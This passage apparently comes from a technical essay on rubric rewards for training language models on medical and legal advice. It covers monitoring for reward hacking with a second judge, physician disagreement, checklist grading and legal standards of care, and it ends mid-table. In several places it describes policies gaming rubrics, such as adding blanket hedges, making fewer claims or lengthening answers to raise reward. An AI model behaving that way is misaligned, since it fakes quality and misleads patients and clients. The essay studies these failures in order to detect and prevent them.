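*Rubric Dropout* graded the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company, using questions outside the training set. On difficult health questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A gap between two judges' scores doesn't prove reward hacking, since one judge may be more lenient. But a constant difference in leniency can't make one score fall while the other rises, so the developer should pay more attention to whether the scores move in opposite directions than to the size of the gap.

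The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so it is too expensive for grading every response but affordable for periodic checks. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs required grades for about a million training responses (12,519 prompts, 16 responses each, five passes through the data). Checking 300 responses with the stronger judge every 25 steps would add about 6,000 grades and increase the grading cost by about 12%.

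A routine for medical or legal advice could look like this:

| When | What to measure | What should stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Share of the judge's credit that experts reject, on the policy's own responses, with penalties checked separately | Frequent wrong credit on the essential criteria (don't start) |
| Every step | Training reward, average length, share of groups with equal scores | Nothing by itself, but a sudden change calls for an early check |
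| Every 20 to 25 steps, on about 300 held-out prompts | Stronger judge's score, exploitation rate, self-internalization gap | Stronger judge's score stays below its best for three checks in a row while the training reward rises |
| Every 100 steps | Rubric-free comparison with the untrained model, raw and length-adjusted scores, expert reading of the highest-scoring answers | The comparison favours the untrained model, or a dangerous answer is among the highest-scoring ones |

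Nobody has tested these exact limits. Waiting for three checks guards against noise. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 300 prompts has a standard error of about 0.012. The medical policy trained with the weak judge lost only about 0.02 from its peak, which is less than twice that error. A rising exploitation rate or a gap that stops closing makes a real decline more likely, so either is a good reason to run the next full check early.

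The rubric-free comparison is a demanding test, and all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' final policies would have failed it. Since the instructions can influence the result, experts should compare some of the same pairs without knowing which model wrote which answer. If the experts consistently disagree with the judge models, the experts' judgement should decide whether training continues. The developer should also keep a separate set of prompts for the final evaluation, because choosing the checkpoint with the best score on the monitoring prompts slightly inflates that score.

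When a run stops, the same measurements help find the cause. If the stronger judge rejects the credit under the same rubric, the developer needs a better judge or clearer criteria. If it accepts the credit but the rubric-free comparison favours the untrained model, the fault probably lies in the rubric or in how the reward combines the criteria. Going back to the best checkpoint recovers the lost quality, but training from there with the same reward would probably cause the same decline.

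## How far experts agree on what good advice is

Experts write the best rubrics, and developers choose a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. But when physicians disagree about whether to accept a reply, the judge has no single right verdict to match. HealthBench includes enough physicians' verdicts to measure how often they disagree.

### Where physicians' verdicts differ

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. They call each combination of conversation, response and criterion a *case*, and almost all cases have verdicts from exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

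Borgohain and Mariathas used *variance decomposition* to find out what the verdicts depend on. With "met" counted as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance measures how widely the verdicts spread around their average. If some physicians said "met" to nearly everything and others to almost nothing, the physician would explain most of the variance. If all physicians said "met" often for some criteria and rarely for others, the criterion would explain most of it. The part that neither explains is the *residual*.

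| Source | Share of the variance in verdicts |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the verdict | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it was about | 15.8% |
| Residual | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means they are about equally strict overall. Removing the verdicts of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% residual as noise in professional judgement, meaning that physicians differ from case to case and one physician may judge the same case differently on another day. But their model has no separate term for the case, so the residual also includes real differences between responses. For example, it includes the difference between a reply that names the urgent signs and one that doesn't, even if every physician agrees on which is which.

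Their other figures allow a rough split of the residual variance into disagreement over the same response and real differences between responses. Two physicians judging the same case disagree about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within cases is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 61% of it is disagreement over the same response. Subtracting the 2.4% for physicians leaves about 59 points of the residual as disagreement and 23 as real differences between responses.

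The same figures give a kappa of about 0.38, since two physicians agree 78% of the time and would agree 65% of the time if they answered at random. The two experts on PRBench had a kappa of 0.589. Their agreement may be higher because PRBench's criteria are specific to each task, while this analysis covers HealthBench's 34 general criteria, but the fields and the graders also differ.

Physicians also disagree when no language model is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a trial in which the kappa for diagnosing major depression was only 0.28, despite written diagnostic criteria. In another study they cite, pathologists who reviewed the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

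### Missing facts and medical uncertainty

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for predictors of disagreement. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. No two medical specialties differed clearly, and models given a numerical representation of the text did no better than guessing.

The clearest result came from labels that physicians had assigned to some of the prompts in a separate exercise:

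| Kind of prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Experts disagreed 28.0% of the time on prompts with missing context or ambiguous wording, and 13.2% of the time on prompts without uncertainty. The odds of disagreement were 0.39 and 0.15 respectively, a ratio of 2.55. For genuine medical uncertainty the ratio was 1.01, with a margin of error from 0.82 to 1.25, so the study found no effect.

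Physicians can agree that a good reply should admit when the medical evidence is weak, but they may disagree about what it should do when a parent doesn't give her child's age. One physician may want the reply to ask, and another may want it to cover the likely ages.

However, the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even if every missing fact were supplied. The comparison also doesn't hold the criteria constant. Physicians disagreed most often, in 30.0% of cases, on criteria about seeking context, and some of the difference may arise because those criteria are harder to apply.

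### What this means for rubric writers

The wording of a rubric may still matter. The 34 criteria had already passed a consensus process, and the study didn't test whether rewriting a vague one would make physicians agree more. It does suggest that replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would do little to improve agreement.

Asking more physicians about each verdict should help more. Suppose three quarters of physicians would say that a reply meets a criterion. A random physician gives the minority verdict 25% of the time, a majority of three gives it 16% of the time, and a majority of five 10%. If physicians are evenly split, though, more votes won't produce a reliable majority. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the full set of verdicts, so that a developer can distinguish a model's mistake from its agreement with a minority of physicians.

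When a question leaves out facts, the drafters can agree in advance on how a reply should handle the gap, as in criterion (b) of the eviction rubric, which covers the tenant's jurisdiction. Graders then don't each have to decide whether the reply should have asked for the missing facts.

### Clinicians rating whole answers

Clinicians agree more on whether an answer is broadly good than on its exact grade. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a form for clinicians who assess AI output. They rate ten qualities, such as accuracy, safety, empathy and recognition of uncertainty, on four levels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A panel of 23 experts helped replace an early draft's scale of −10 to +10 with these four levels.

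Fifteen clinicians, all investigators on the study, tested the form on 250 items. These were replies to health questions on Reddit, medical images and videos, answers to pharmacy training questions, and letters between doctors. Two clinicians gave the same rating between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time, depending on the task. After the researchers merged the four levels into "agree" and "disagree", the range was 59.3% to 79.6%.

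Merging levels can only raise agreement, because ratings that matched before still match. But the size of the increase shows that clinicians often agreed on whether an answer was acceptable and differed on how good it was. Such differences are less of a problem for a test that only needs to find bad answers than for training, where 16 responses from one policy may all be broadly acceptable and the update then depends on smaller differences between them.

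Clinicians using the form are asked to imagine an expert's answer before they rate anything. Only three of the 15 felt very confident they could do this, and eight felt somewhat confident. Nobody recorded the imagined answers, so the study can't show how much they differed.

Fifty of the Reddit replies came from users whom the forum's moderators had tagged as physicians. On nine of the ten qualities, at least 45% of the ratings for these replies were negative. The replies were brief help for strangers rather than full consultations, and the researchers did not verify the users' credentials. Still, this suggests that advice doctors actually give may score badly on a form that experts designed.

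### Checklists in medical examinations

Medical schools have debated for decades whether examiners can identify a good doctor with a checklist. In an *objective structured clinical examination*, or OSCE, candidates move between stations and perform a task at each one, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner either ticks actions on a checklist or gives *global ratings*, which grade the performance more broadly.

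The best-known criticism of checklists is Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. At two psychiatry stations, global ratings rose with the candidates' expertise, but checklist scores did not. A likely explanation is that a student can collect points by asking every question on the list, while an experienced doctor asks fewer and spends more time listening and explaining, which earns no credit on a checklist that counts questions.

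*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* also found weaknesses in checklists. Among 144 doctors in training, checklist scores correlated at only 0.19 with global ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Global ratings correlated with knowledge test scores (0.27), but checklist scores did not clearly correlate with them (0.14). The checklist was also unreliable, and an unreliable score can't correlate strongly with anything, so these results count against that particular checklist more than against checklists in general.

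Later studies mostly support checklists. Wood and Pugh repeated the comparison with internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years, at 27 stations. Global ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station. At 13 stations, the two rose equally. This evidence is much broader than that from two psychiatry stations, but all the candidates were still in training, so it doesn't show whether a checklist can distinguish a good resident from a doctor with twenty years of practice.

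A systematic review of 45 studies, cited in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020), also found a stronger case for checklists than earlier work had suggested. The average correlation between checklist scores and global ratings was 0.76, and examiners agreed with each other about equally well under both methods. Global ratings were more consistent from one station to the next. However, nearly half the studies were about surgery, and many others were about procedures such as endoscopy. Checklists suit procedures better than conversations with frightened patients, because a procedure has steps that nearly everyone should take.

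Grading each item on a scale, instead of yes or no, may also help. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound, both methods distinguished levels of expertise among 45 physicians, but the checklist, which had five levels per item, was more reliable.

Homer and colleagues argue that critics of checklists often have an outdated kind in mind. Their medical school's checklists have about 13 items per station. Some items combine related actions, such as those involved in prescribing, and have three levels of performance. Important items carry more weight. To test the weights, the researchers rescored a final-year examination of 13 stations with a simpler scheme. The result changed for only eight candidates, who made up 3% of the total but roughly 30% of those near the pass mark. The original weights also gave slightly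 better measures of quality. Weights can therefore have a large effect on close decisions, which are common in training, even when they change few results overall.

Examinations are also a limited guide to training. Homer and colleagues' school keeps its scoring sheets secret, and a candidate encounters each one only briefly, whereas a policy can learn what its rubrics reward from thousands of scored responses.

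### Sadler's case against preset criteria

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, makes a more general objection about *divergent* tasks, which have no single best answer. His examples include essays, clinical consultations and client interviews. Two good pieces of work may differ greatly in structure and content, and assessing them takes skilled judgement that "is not reducible to a set of measures or formal procedures".

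Sadler compares two ways to grade such work. In *analytic* grading, the assessor judges each preset criterion separately and combines the results, often with a weighted sum, as most rubric rewards do. In *holistic* grading, the assessor first judges the work as a whole, then uses criteria to explain that judgment.

He argues that even assessors who made no mistakes would give many works different grades under the two methods, because preset criteria often miss special characteristics of a particular work. If he is right, a more accurate judge can't close the gap between the two grades, since it would still be applying criteria that miss those characteristics. The reversal in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free comparison fits this argument.

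But a difference between two grades doesn't show which is right. Sadler assumes that each work has a true level of quality, though he admits this is open to question. His alternative also requires assessors whose overall judgement deserves trust. Clinicians agreed exactly on as few as 30.8% of ratings, so one clinician's holistic grade is a weak standard for training. A language model that gives one overall score would be more consistent, but it may lack the skill Sadler's argument depends on.

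Sadler excludes tasks for which the criteria fully define quality. His example is a technical solution that assessors can test for correctness, efficiency and robustness. Mathematics and programming tasks in reinforcement learning are similar, and fixed checks work best for them.

Graders of legal essays partly solve this problem by comparing the essays with one another. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes essay questions for many American states, has long advised graders to rank the essays in a group and spread the grades across the scale. The graders also receive an analysis of the legal issues, which gives them criteria to apply. As with GRPO, a high grade means only that an answer was better than the others in its group.

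### More than one acceptable opinion

Courts have to decide whether a particular doctor or lawyer was negligent even when professionals disagree about good practice. The starting point in English law is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors gave without a muscle-relaxing drug. Some doctors used the drug, while others avoided it because of its risks. The hospital won after the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if another body of opinion disagrees.

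Later cases limited this test:

- In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, though it expected this to be rare.
- In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court stopped using the test for warnings about risk. A doctor must take reasonable care to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, or that the doctor should know matters to this patient.
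- In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that professional opinion still decides which alternative treatments are reasonable. The doctor must then tell the patient about those alternatives.

The courts apply a similar standard to lawyers, and following common practice doesn't always protect them. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master*, a Hong Kong case reported in 1984, solicitors had followed the usual local practice for completing a property deal. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Hong Kong, found them negligent because the practice carried an obvious risk that they could easily have avoided.

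This standard separates negligent advice from acceptable advice, but doesn't rank acceptable opinions. A reward often does, sometimes without good reason. Suppose responsible doctors disagree about whether a feverish child in a certain condition needs an examination the same day. In a group of 16 replies, eight recommend a same-day examination and eight recommend careful watching at home. The replies are otherwise equally good, and the physician who wrote the rubric prefers the examination. Under GRPO, the eight replies that recommend it get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Lowering the criterion's weight doesn't change this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the weight. The policy will eventually stop recommending watching at home, even though many responsible doctors would recommend it.

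A better criterion would accept either recommendation if the reply gives a sound reason for it and names the signs that would change the advice. This follows *Bolam* in allowing both opinions and *Bolitho* in requiring a logical basis. But to write it, the drafter has to know that responsible doctors disagree, and a physician working alone may not realise that.

*Montgomery* raises a different problem, which is that agreement among physicians doesn't settle what a patient would want to know. A rubric for the worried parent could therefore benefit if its writers asked parents which risks and symptoms they would want a reply to explain, and had a physician check the facts.

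### Rules and standards

Legal theorists would call most rubric criteria *rules* and the test of reasonable practice a *standard*. For example, a speed limit of 50 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when their requirements are decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, but they leave much of what a standard requires for a court to decide afterwards.

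Rules therefore take more work to write than standards, but less work each time someone applies them. Kaplow concluded that rules make more sense for situations that arise often and resemble one another, because one decision then serves many cases. Standards suit rare and varied situations, where lawmakers writing a rule would spend effort on details that seldom matter.

Training a policy repeats the same situation many times. A rubric for one question costs about $177 at LexRubric's prices. If an expert charged $10 to read each response, the rubric would be cheaper from the eighteenth response onward. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs graded 80 responses to each prompt, so a fixed rubric would be clearly cheaper than expert judgement there. A real consultation is closer to Kaplow's rare case, since the next tenant will have a different lease, judge and reason for falling behind on the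 rent.

Language models complicate this argument because they make standards easy to apply too. A developer can use a judge model to pick which of two replies a reasonable lawyer would prefer, without writing any criteria, so rules save much less effort. But the meaning of "reasonable" then depends on the judge model in each comparison, whereas a lawyer can read and correct a written criterion before training begins.

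With a fixed rubric, graders also answer the same questions about every response. This makes grading more consistent, although the physicians' verdicts show that people can still disagree about the answers. Using one judge model throughout reduces this variation, but where experts are divided, its grades may consistently match one side's view.

The drawback is that rules fit individual cases less well. A rule penalises some harmless conduct and permits some harmful conduct. A driver going 49 miles per hour in thick fog obeys the speed limit but is still dangerous. Criterion (a) requires a reply to state the tenant's deadline for a written answer. If she says she has already filed one, the most useful reply would explain how to prepare for the hearing, but it could lose 10 points for leaving out the deadline. A drafter can add an exception once someone has thought of this case, though a competent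 lawyer reading her message wouldn't need it in writing.

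## Errors and strengths that fixed criteria miss

Many of the requirements that protect a client or patient from serious harm follow from the question, so an expert can list them before any model has answered, and a competent judge can check them one by one. A lawyer drafting a rubric for the eviction summons knows that the reply must give the deadline, must not tell the tenant to ignore the court, and should find out where she lives. A physician drafting one for the feverish child knows that trouble breathing calls for an emergency referral.

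Other faults depend on what a particular reply says. A reply about the fever may be wrong about ibuprofen or a cough syrup, or cite a study that doesn't exist. The drafter can't list every such mistake. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how often rubric scores reflect these mistakes.

### Known errors in medical answers

The University of Oxford researchers started with 13 types of error that earlier studies had found in medical answers from language models. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, a benchmark built from online clinical cases. For each answer, two models identified which types of error could apply. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite then inserted one error without reference to the rubric and left the rest of the answer unchanged. A program checked the size of the edit, and another model checked that the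 error was present and could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment. The benchmark's usual judge then graded the original and edited answers with the benchmark's rubric.

| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Error lowered the score | Score unchanged | Error raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

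HealthBench Professional probably did worst because it has only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in the HealthBench sample.

Even these figures may overstate how often the rubrics catch errors. Inserting an error shouldn't improve an answer, so the score increases in the last column probably come mostly from inconsistent judging. If inconsistency lowers scores about as often as it raises them, the error itself lowered the score under the HealthBench rubrics in only about 20% of pairs (31.1 minus 11.2).

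Changing the judge helped a little. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, GPT-4.1 scored the faulty answer lower in 30.8% of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39.8% and GLM 5.2 in 40.9%. But GLM 5.2 also scored the faulty answer higher in 17.2% of pairs.

Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) then judged whether the error in each of 117 pairs could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Two of them reviewed each pair. They answered yes in 80.3% of reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs. The last column of the next table gives the share of yes answers for each type of error, based on only 18 reviews per type. The other columns give the HealthBench results.

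| Type of error | Score fell | Unchanged | Score rose | Could change diagnosis or management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a patient who needs care to wait | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 100% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 94% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 94% |
| Sending a patient to urgent care needlessly | 46.6% | 41.8% | 11.6% | 72% |
| Leaving out a critical step | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% | 94% |
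| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% | 78% |
| Overgeneralising from a study | 20.3% | 69.7% | 9.9% | 67% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 100% |
| Adding an unsupported diagnosis | 19.0% | 66.8% | 14.2% | 72% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 50% |
| Unwarranted confidence | 17.8% | 72.6% | 9.6% | 67% |
| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 100% |

The thirteenth type, failing to ask for information, had only six pairs on HealthBench. It had 64 pairs on LiveMedBench and lowered the score in 20% of them. So rubrics often have no criterion that lowers the score when a response omits a necessary question, even though a drafter could list that question in advance.

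The rubrics did best with patients who needed urgent care, presumably because physicians think of emergencies when they write criteria. They did badly with doses and thresholds, although every reviewer thought those errors could change a patient's care. In a threshold error, the response recommends the right action but gives the wrong number, such as a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80. Both answers would meet a criterion that requires a blood pressure target but doesn't specify the number.

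The reviewers disagreed about invented evidence. In one pair, the editing model had attached a fictitious registry of 15,000 cases to a correct statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this wouldn't affect the patient's care, but a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent.

Errors also affected the score less often in longer answers. When the researchers replaced o3 with OpenBioLLM-70B, a weaker medical model whose answers are less than half as long, inserted errors lowered the score in 46.7% of pairs instead of 30.8%. Answer length explained 35% to 43% of the differences between answering models. Training against a rubric often lengthens answers, so errors may affect the score less often as training goes on, even if the judge doesn't get worse.

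These errors were artificial, and Farrow and colleagues didn't check that the original answers were free of mistakes. The experiment therefore shows how an error affects rubric scores, but not how often a trained policy would make one.

### Broad criteria and specific criteria

A broad criterion such as "must be medically accurate" covers every wrong dose, but the judge has to know the right dose to apply it. A specific criterion that states the right dose removes that requirement but covers only that dose. Farrow and colleagues compared the two approaches on 490 medical questions from MedHallu, a dataset that pairs a correct answer with a plausible false one.

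The first rubric had the same 12 general criteria for every question. The second came from OpenRubrics, a model that writes fairly general criteria for each question. The third came from the RubricHub method, which produced about 29 criteria per question, most of them about particular facts. The table shows the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. A tie counts as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

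| Judge | Same general criteria | OpenRubrics | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 | 0.626 | 0.785 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.669 | 0.826 |

Specific facts helped the weakest judge most, raising its result by 0.20, compared with 0.03 for GPT-4.1. Writing criteria for each question isn't enough by itself. With GPT-4.1, the OpenRubrics criteria did worse than the fixed general list, which at least included an instruction to check the facts. Removing the fact-checking criteria from the RubricHub rubrics on the hardest questions lowered GPT-4.1's result from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised ties from 3.6% to 39%.

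However, the test was unusually easy for RubricHub because the model writing its criteria could read most of the research abstract that the correct answer came from. On the hardest questions, a small model that only checked whether each answer agreed with that abstract did nearly as well. A physician writing a rubric seldom has a text that contains the facts a reply will need.

Adding a criterion for each known type of error is a compromise between the two. On part of HealthBench, a judge using such criteria detected 90.6% of invented evidence, 86.4% of needless urgent referrals and 61.8% of wrong treatments. But it also often marked real studies as invented, particularly those published after its training data ended. A policy trained with the invented-evidence criterion might learn to stop citing recent research.

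### Checking claims against a search

Checking the claims an answer makes doesn't require anyone to predict its errors in advance. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs of HealthBench answers in which both answers had the same rubric score. A model split each answer into separate claims, searched for evidence on each one and decided whether the evidence supported it.

The inserted error was among the extracted claims 88.7% of the time. The check then judged 87.5% of these errors to be unsupported, so overall it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed. It worked best on invented evidence, wrong doses and unsupported diagnoses, which are among the hardest errors for a rubric to anticipate. The researchers excluded errors of omission because a missing step leaves no claim to check.

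The check also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of these may have been mistakes by o3, but nobody verified them independently. If the check were used as a training penalty, it would lower the reward of more than half the original answers, and the policy could avoid the penalty by making fewer claims.

### What a reply leaves out, and what it should leave out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) studied harm from both omissions and bad recommendations. The researchers based 100 cases on messages in which Stanford doctors asked a specialist for advice. Eight language models suggested possible actions, good and bad, which the researchers condensed to 4,249, or about 42 per case. Three physicians rated each action on a scale from 1 (recommending it could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm).

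The main comparison covered 20 language models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's MedGemma, and four medical tools that search reference sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

The study measures models with a rubric, so it doesn't test what rubrics miss. Taken together with Farrow and colleagues' results, though, it is concerning. Deleting a critical step lowered the HealthBench score only a third of the time, even though fixed criteria seem ideal for catching omissions, since a drafter can list each required step.

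Wu and colleagues' list also covers whether the advice does too much for the problem. For a simple urinary infection, the appropriate actions include a urine test and a standard antibiotic, while the inappropriate ones include advanced imaging, opioids and a trip to the emergency room. A reply that recommends everything therefore loses points for the excess, which it wouldn't under a rubric that lists only desirable items. The scoring also gives a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one, whereas PRBench's largest weight is ten times its smallest.

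The physicians rated only medical harm to the patient, so a wasteful but harmless test lowers a reply's score slightly. An action that matches nothing on the list doesn't affect the score, even if it is brilliant or dangerous.

Triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, also requires proportion, because advice can be too urgent or not urgent enough. Farrow and colleagues included both errors partly because of a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine*, in which Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health's triage recommendations rather than a rubric. In Farrow and colleagues' own test, HealthBench rubrics registered needless urgency much less often than dangerous delay (46.6% against 72.8%). Training a policy on these rubrics would therefore discourage delay more than needless urgency. That may be the right priority, but the policy would still send some parents to hospital at night unnecessarily.

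Long lists of criteria can also undervalue a physician's choice of what to leave out. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case. Physicians at leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers, which met an average of 10.2 criteria. The 11 models in the main test, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, averaged between 11.9 and 15.6, even though GPT-5.1 graded them more strictly than physicians tend to.

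The models may have given more complete advice, or the lists may contain many items that a busy, competent doctor would reasonably omit. The same doubt applies to a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, in which 101 physicians wrote plans for the NOHARM cases. Even with help from GPT-5.4, they scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out appropriate suggestions that the model had made. Wu and colleagues see this as a missed opportunity, but they also note that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and that the judge often counted a step as missing when the plan only implied it. Counting criteria can't settle whether the doctors overlooked these items or were right to leave them out, but other physicians could settle it by comparing the whole answers.

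### Averages and local practice

Even if each rubric is sound, an average over many questions can hide a serious weakness. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an analysis in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench. Of these, 89 (26.8%) were about postpartum depression, 15 (4.5%) about suicidal crisis, five (1.5%) about eating disorders and three (0.9%) about psychosis.

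If a model's score on suicidal crises fell by 40 points, its mental health average would fall by less than two points, and its average over all 5,000 HealthBench conversations would fall by about a tenth of a point. Three conversations about psychosis are too few to judge how well a model handles it. Average training rewards have the same weakness, since a policy can get worse at a rare, dangerous kind of question while its average reward rises.

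In the same analysis, mental health scores ranged from 3.4 points below a system's overall score to 4.7 points above it, on a 100-point scale. These differences are small and estimated from a sample of 500 conversations, so the uneven mix of topics is the more worrying finding.

Zheng and colleagues try to expose weak answers with a score that gives no credit to answers meeting fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria, roughly the physicians' average, and partial credit from there up. The models met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria but scored only 17.8% to 32.9%. Most of that gap comes from the formula, since an answer that meets 15 criteria, or 50%, scores (15 − 9)/21, or 29%. The score also favours uneven models. A model that meets 5 criteria in one case and 25 in another averages 38%, while one that meets 15 in both averages 29%. A developer worried about rare failures should therefore look at the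 worst answers directly.

Good advice also depends on where the patient lives. A criterion that requires a reply to say "call 911" works in the United States but not in China, where the ambulance number is 120. ClinConsensus bases its criteria on Chinese practice and includes compliance with local regulations. Wu and colleagues instead had specialists from other institutions revise the Stanford recommendations, partly to remove habits peculiar to one hospital. General recommendations are easier to reuse, but they can't specify which services are available near a patient. A rubric that includes local details needs a new review before use elsewhere.

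### Legal advice

Law varies by place even more than medicine does. Fixed criteria can cover some of this variation, as LexRubric's shared standards do. Chen and colleagues also compared judge models' verdicts with human verdicts, which tests whether a judge model applies the criteria correctly. A judge model could pass that test and still score some answers higher than lawyers would rank them after reading them whole.

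The eviction rubric shows how this could happen. Criterion (b) accepts a reply that either asks for the tenant's jurisdiction or addresses it, so a reply that assumes the tenant lives in California and explains California law correctly could earn the points and mislead a tenant in Ohio. Requiring the reply to ask, or to name the place where each rule applies, would fix this. But the rubric still couldn't include the law of every place a reply might mention. Like doses, legal rules differ in their details, so a rubric would probably miss many errors in those details.

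If a legislature extends a filing deadline after the lawyer has finished the rubric, training can push the model away from the current law. Suppose 15 of 16 otherwise equally good replies give the old deadline and one gives the new one. Under GRPO, the only correct reply gets an advantage of about −3.9. A better judge would only apply the outdated criterion more reliably. A judge without a search tool might also lack information about the new law, just as the medical judge wrongly treated recent studies as made up.

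Yes-or-no criteria work poorly for unsettled questions. Suppose courts in the tenant's state disagree about whether a landlord who accepts rent after giving notice can still use that notice to evict the tenant. A lawyer who expects the tenant to win might write the criterion "says that accepting the rent cancelled the notice", which would reward a reply for claiming more certainty than the law supports. It is better to reward a reply for admitting uncertainty, but if the criterion is loosely worded, a policy could satisfy it by adding "the law may vary" to everything. The criterion should require the reply to identify the specific disagreement and say what the tenant can do despite it, such as keeping proof of the payment and raising the point in her answer to the court.

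The best advice also depends on what the client wants. Suppose the tenant has found another flat and mainly wants to keep an eviction judgment off her record. One reply states the deadline, asks where she lives, names a legal aid office, lists documents and mentions settlement, so it earns all 22 points. Another states the deadline and asks where she lives, then explains how to offer the landlord a moving date in return for a written agreement to drop the case. It also warns her to file her answer on time unless the court has already closed the case. This reply earns only 17 points, or 0.77, because it doesn't name a legal aid office or list documents. She needs the settlement plan most, but it earns the same 2 points as a passing mention of settlement.

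A rubric writer who knows what a client wants can write criteria for it. Often the client doesn't say, and tenants with the same summons may want to stay, get more time or recover a deposit. The rubric can then credit a reply for asking what the client wants, but the quality of the later advice depends on the answer. LexRubric sorts its criteria into six dimensions, none of them specifically about the client's aims, and about two thirds of the criteria concern legal accuracy or reasoning.

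A good lawyer may also notice something that the rubric's author didn't. Suppose the tenant mentions in passing that the company suing her isn't the one named on her lease. The mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as a sale of the building, but it could also give her a defence. A reply that points this out earns no points for it under the eviction rubric. If it leaves out the legal aid office to make room, it loses 3 points and scores 0.86, below a routine reply that meets every criterion. The policy would then learn to give the routine reply.

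Wu and colleagues' method of collecting possible actions could reduce this problem. Several lawyers and models could suggest strategies for the same case, and other lawyers could rate the strategies and mark which are acceptable alternatives. The resulting list would still omit some sound strategies. A broad criterion, such as "identifies any other sound defence the facts support", could credit these, but only if the judge knows enough law to distinguish a valid defence from an invalid one written in legal language.

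## Deciding what to leave to a fixed rubric and what to check by other means

A lawyer can list much of what the tenant needs in advance, but a reply can also fail or excel in ways the lawyer didn't foresee. A developer therefore has to decide, for each property of a good reply, whether to put it in the rubric or check it some other way.

### Sorting the properties of an answer

Four questions settle most cases:

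1. Can someone state the property before reading any replies?
2. Do experts agree on it?
3. Can a judge see it in the text, without looking anything up?
4. Can another strength make up for its absence?

A property belongs in the rubric if experts can state it in advance and agree on it, and a judge can see it in the text. It should be an ordinary weighted criterion if other strengths can make up for its absence. Otherwise, it should be a condition that a reply must meet before its other strengths count in full. A property that depends on outside facts needs a rule, meaning a program that looks those facts up. A property that nobody can state in advance needs either a rubric-free comparison of whole replies or an expert reader.

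Here is how this works for the eviction summons:

| Property of the reply | Stated in advance? | Experts agree? | Visible in the text? | Can other strengths make up for it? | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
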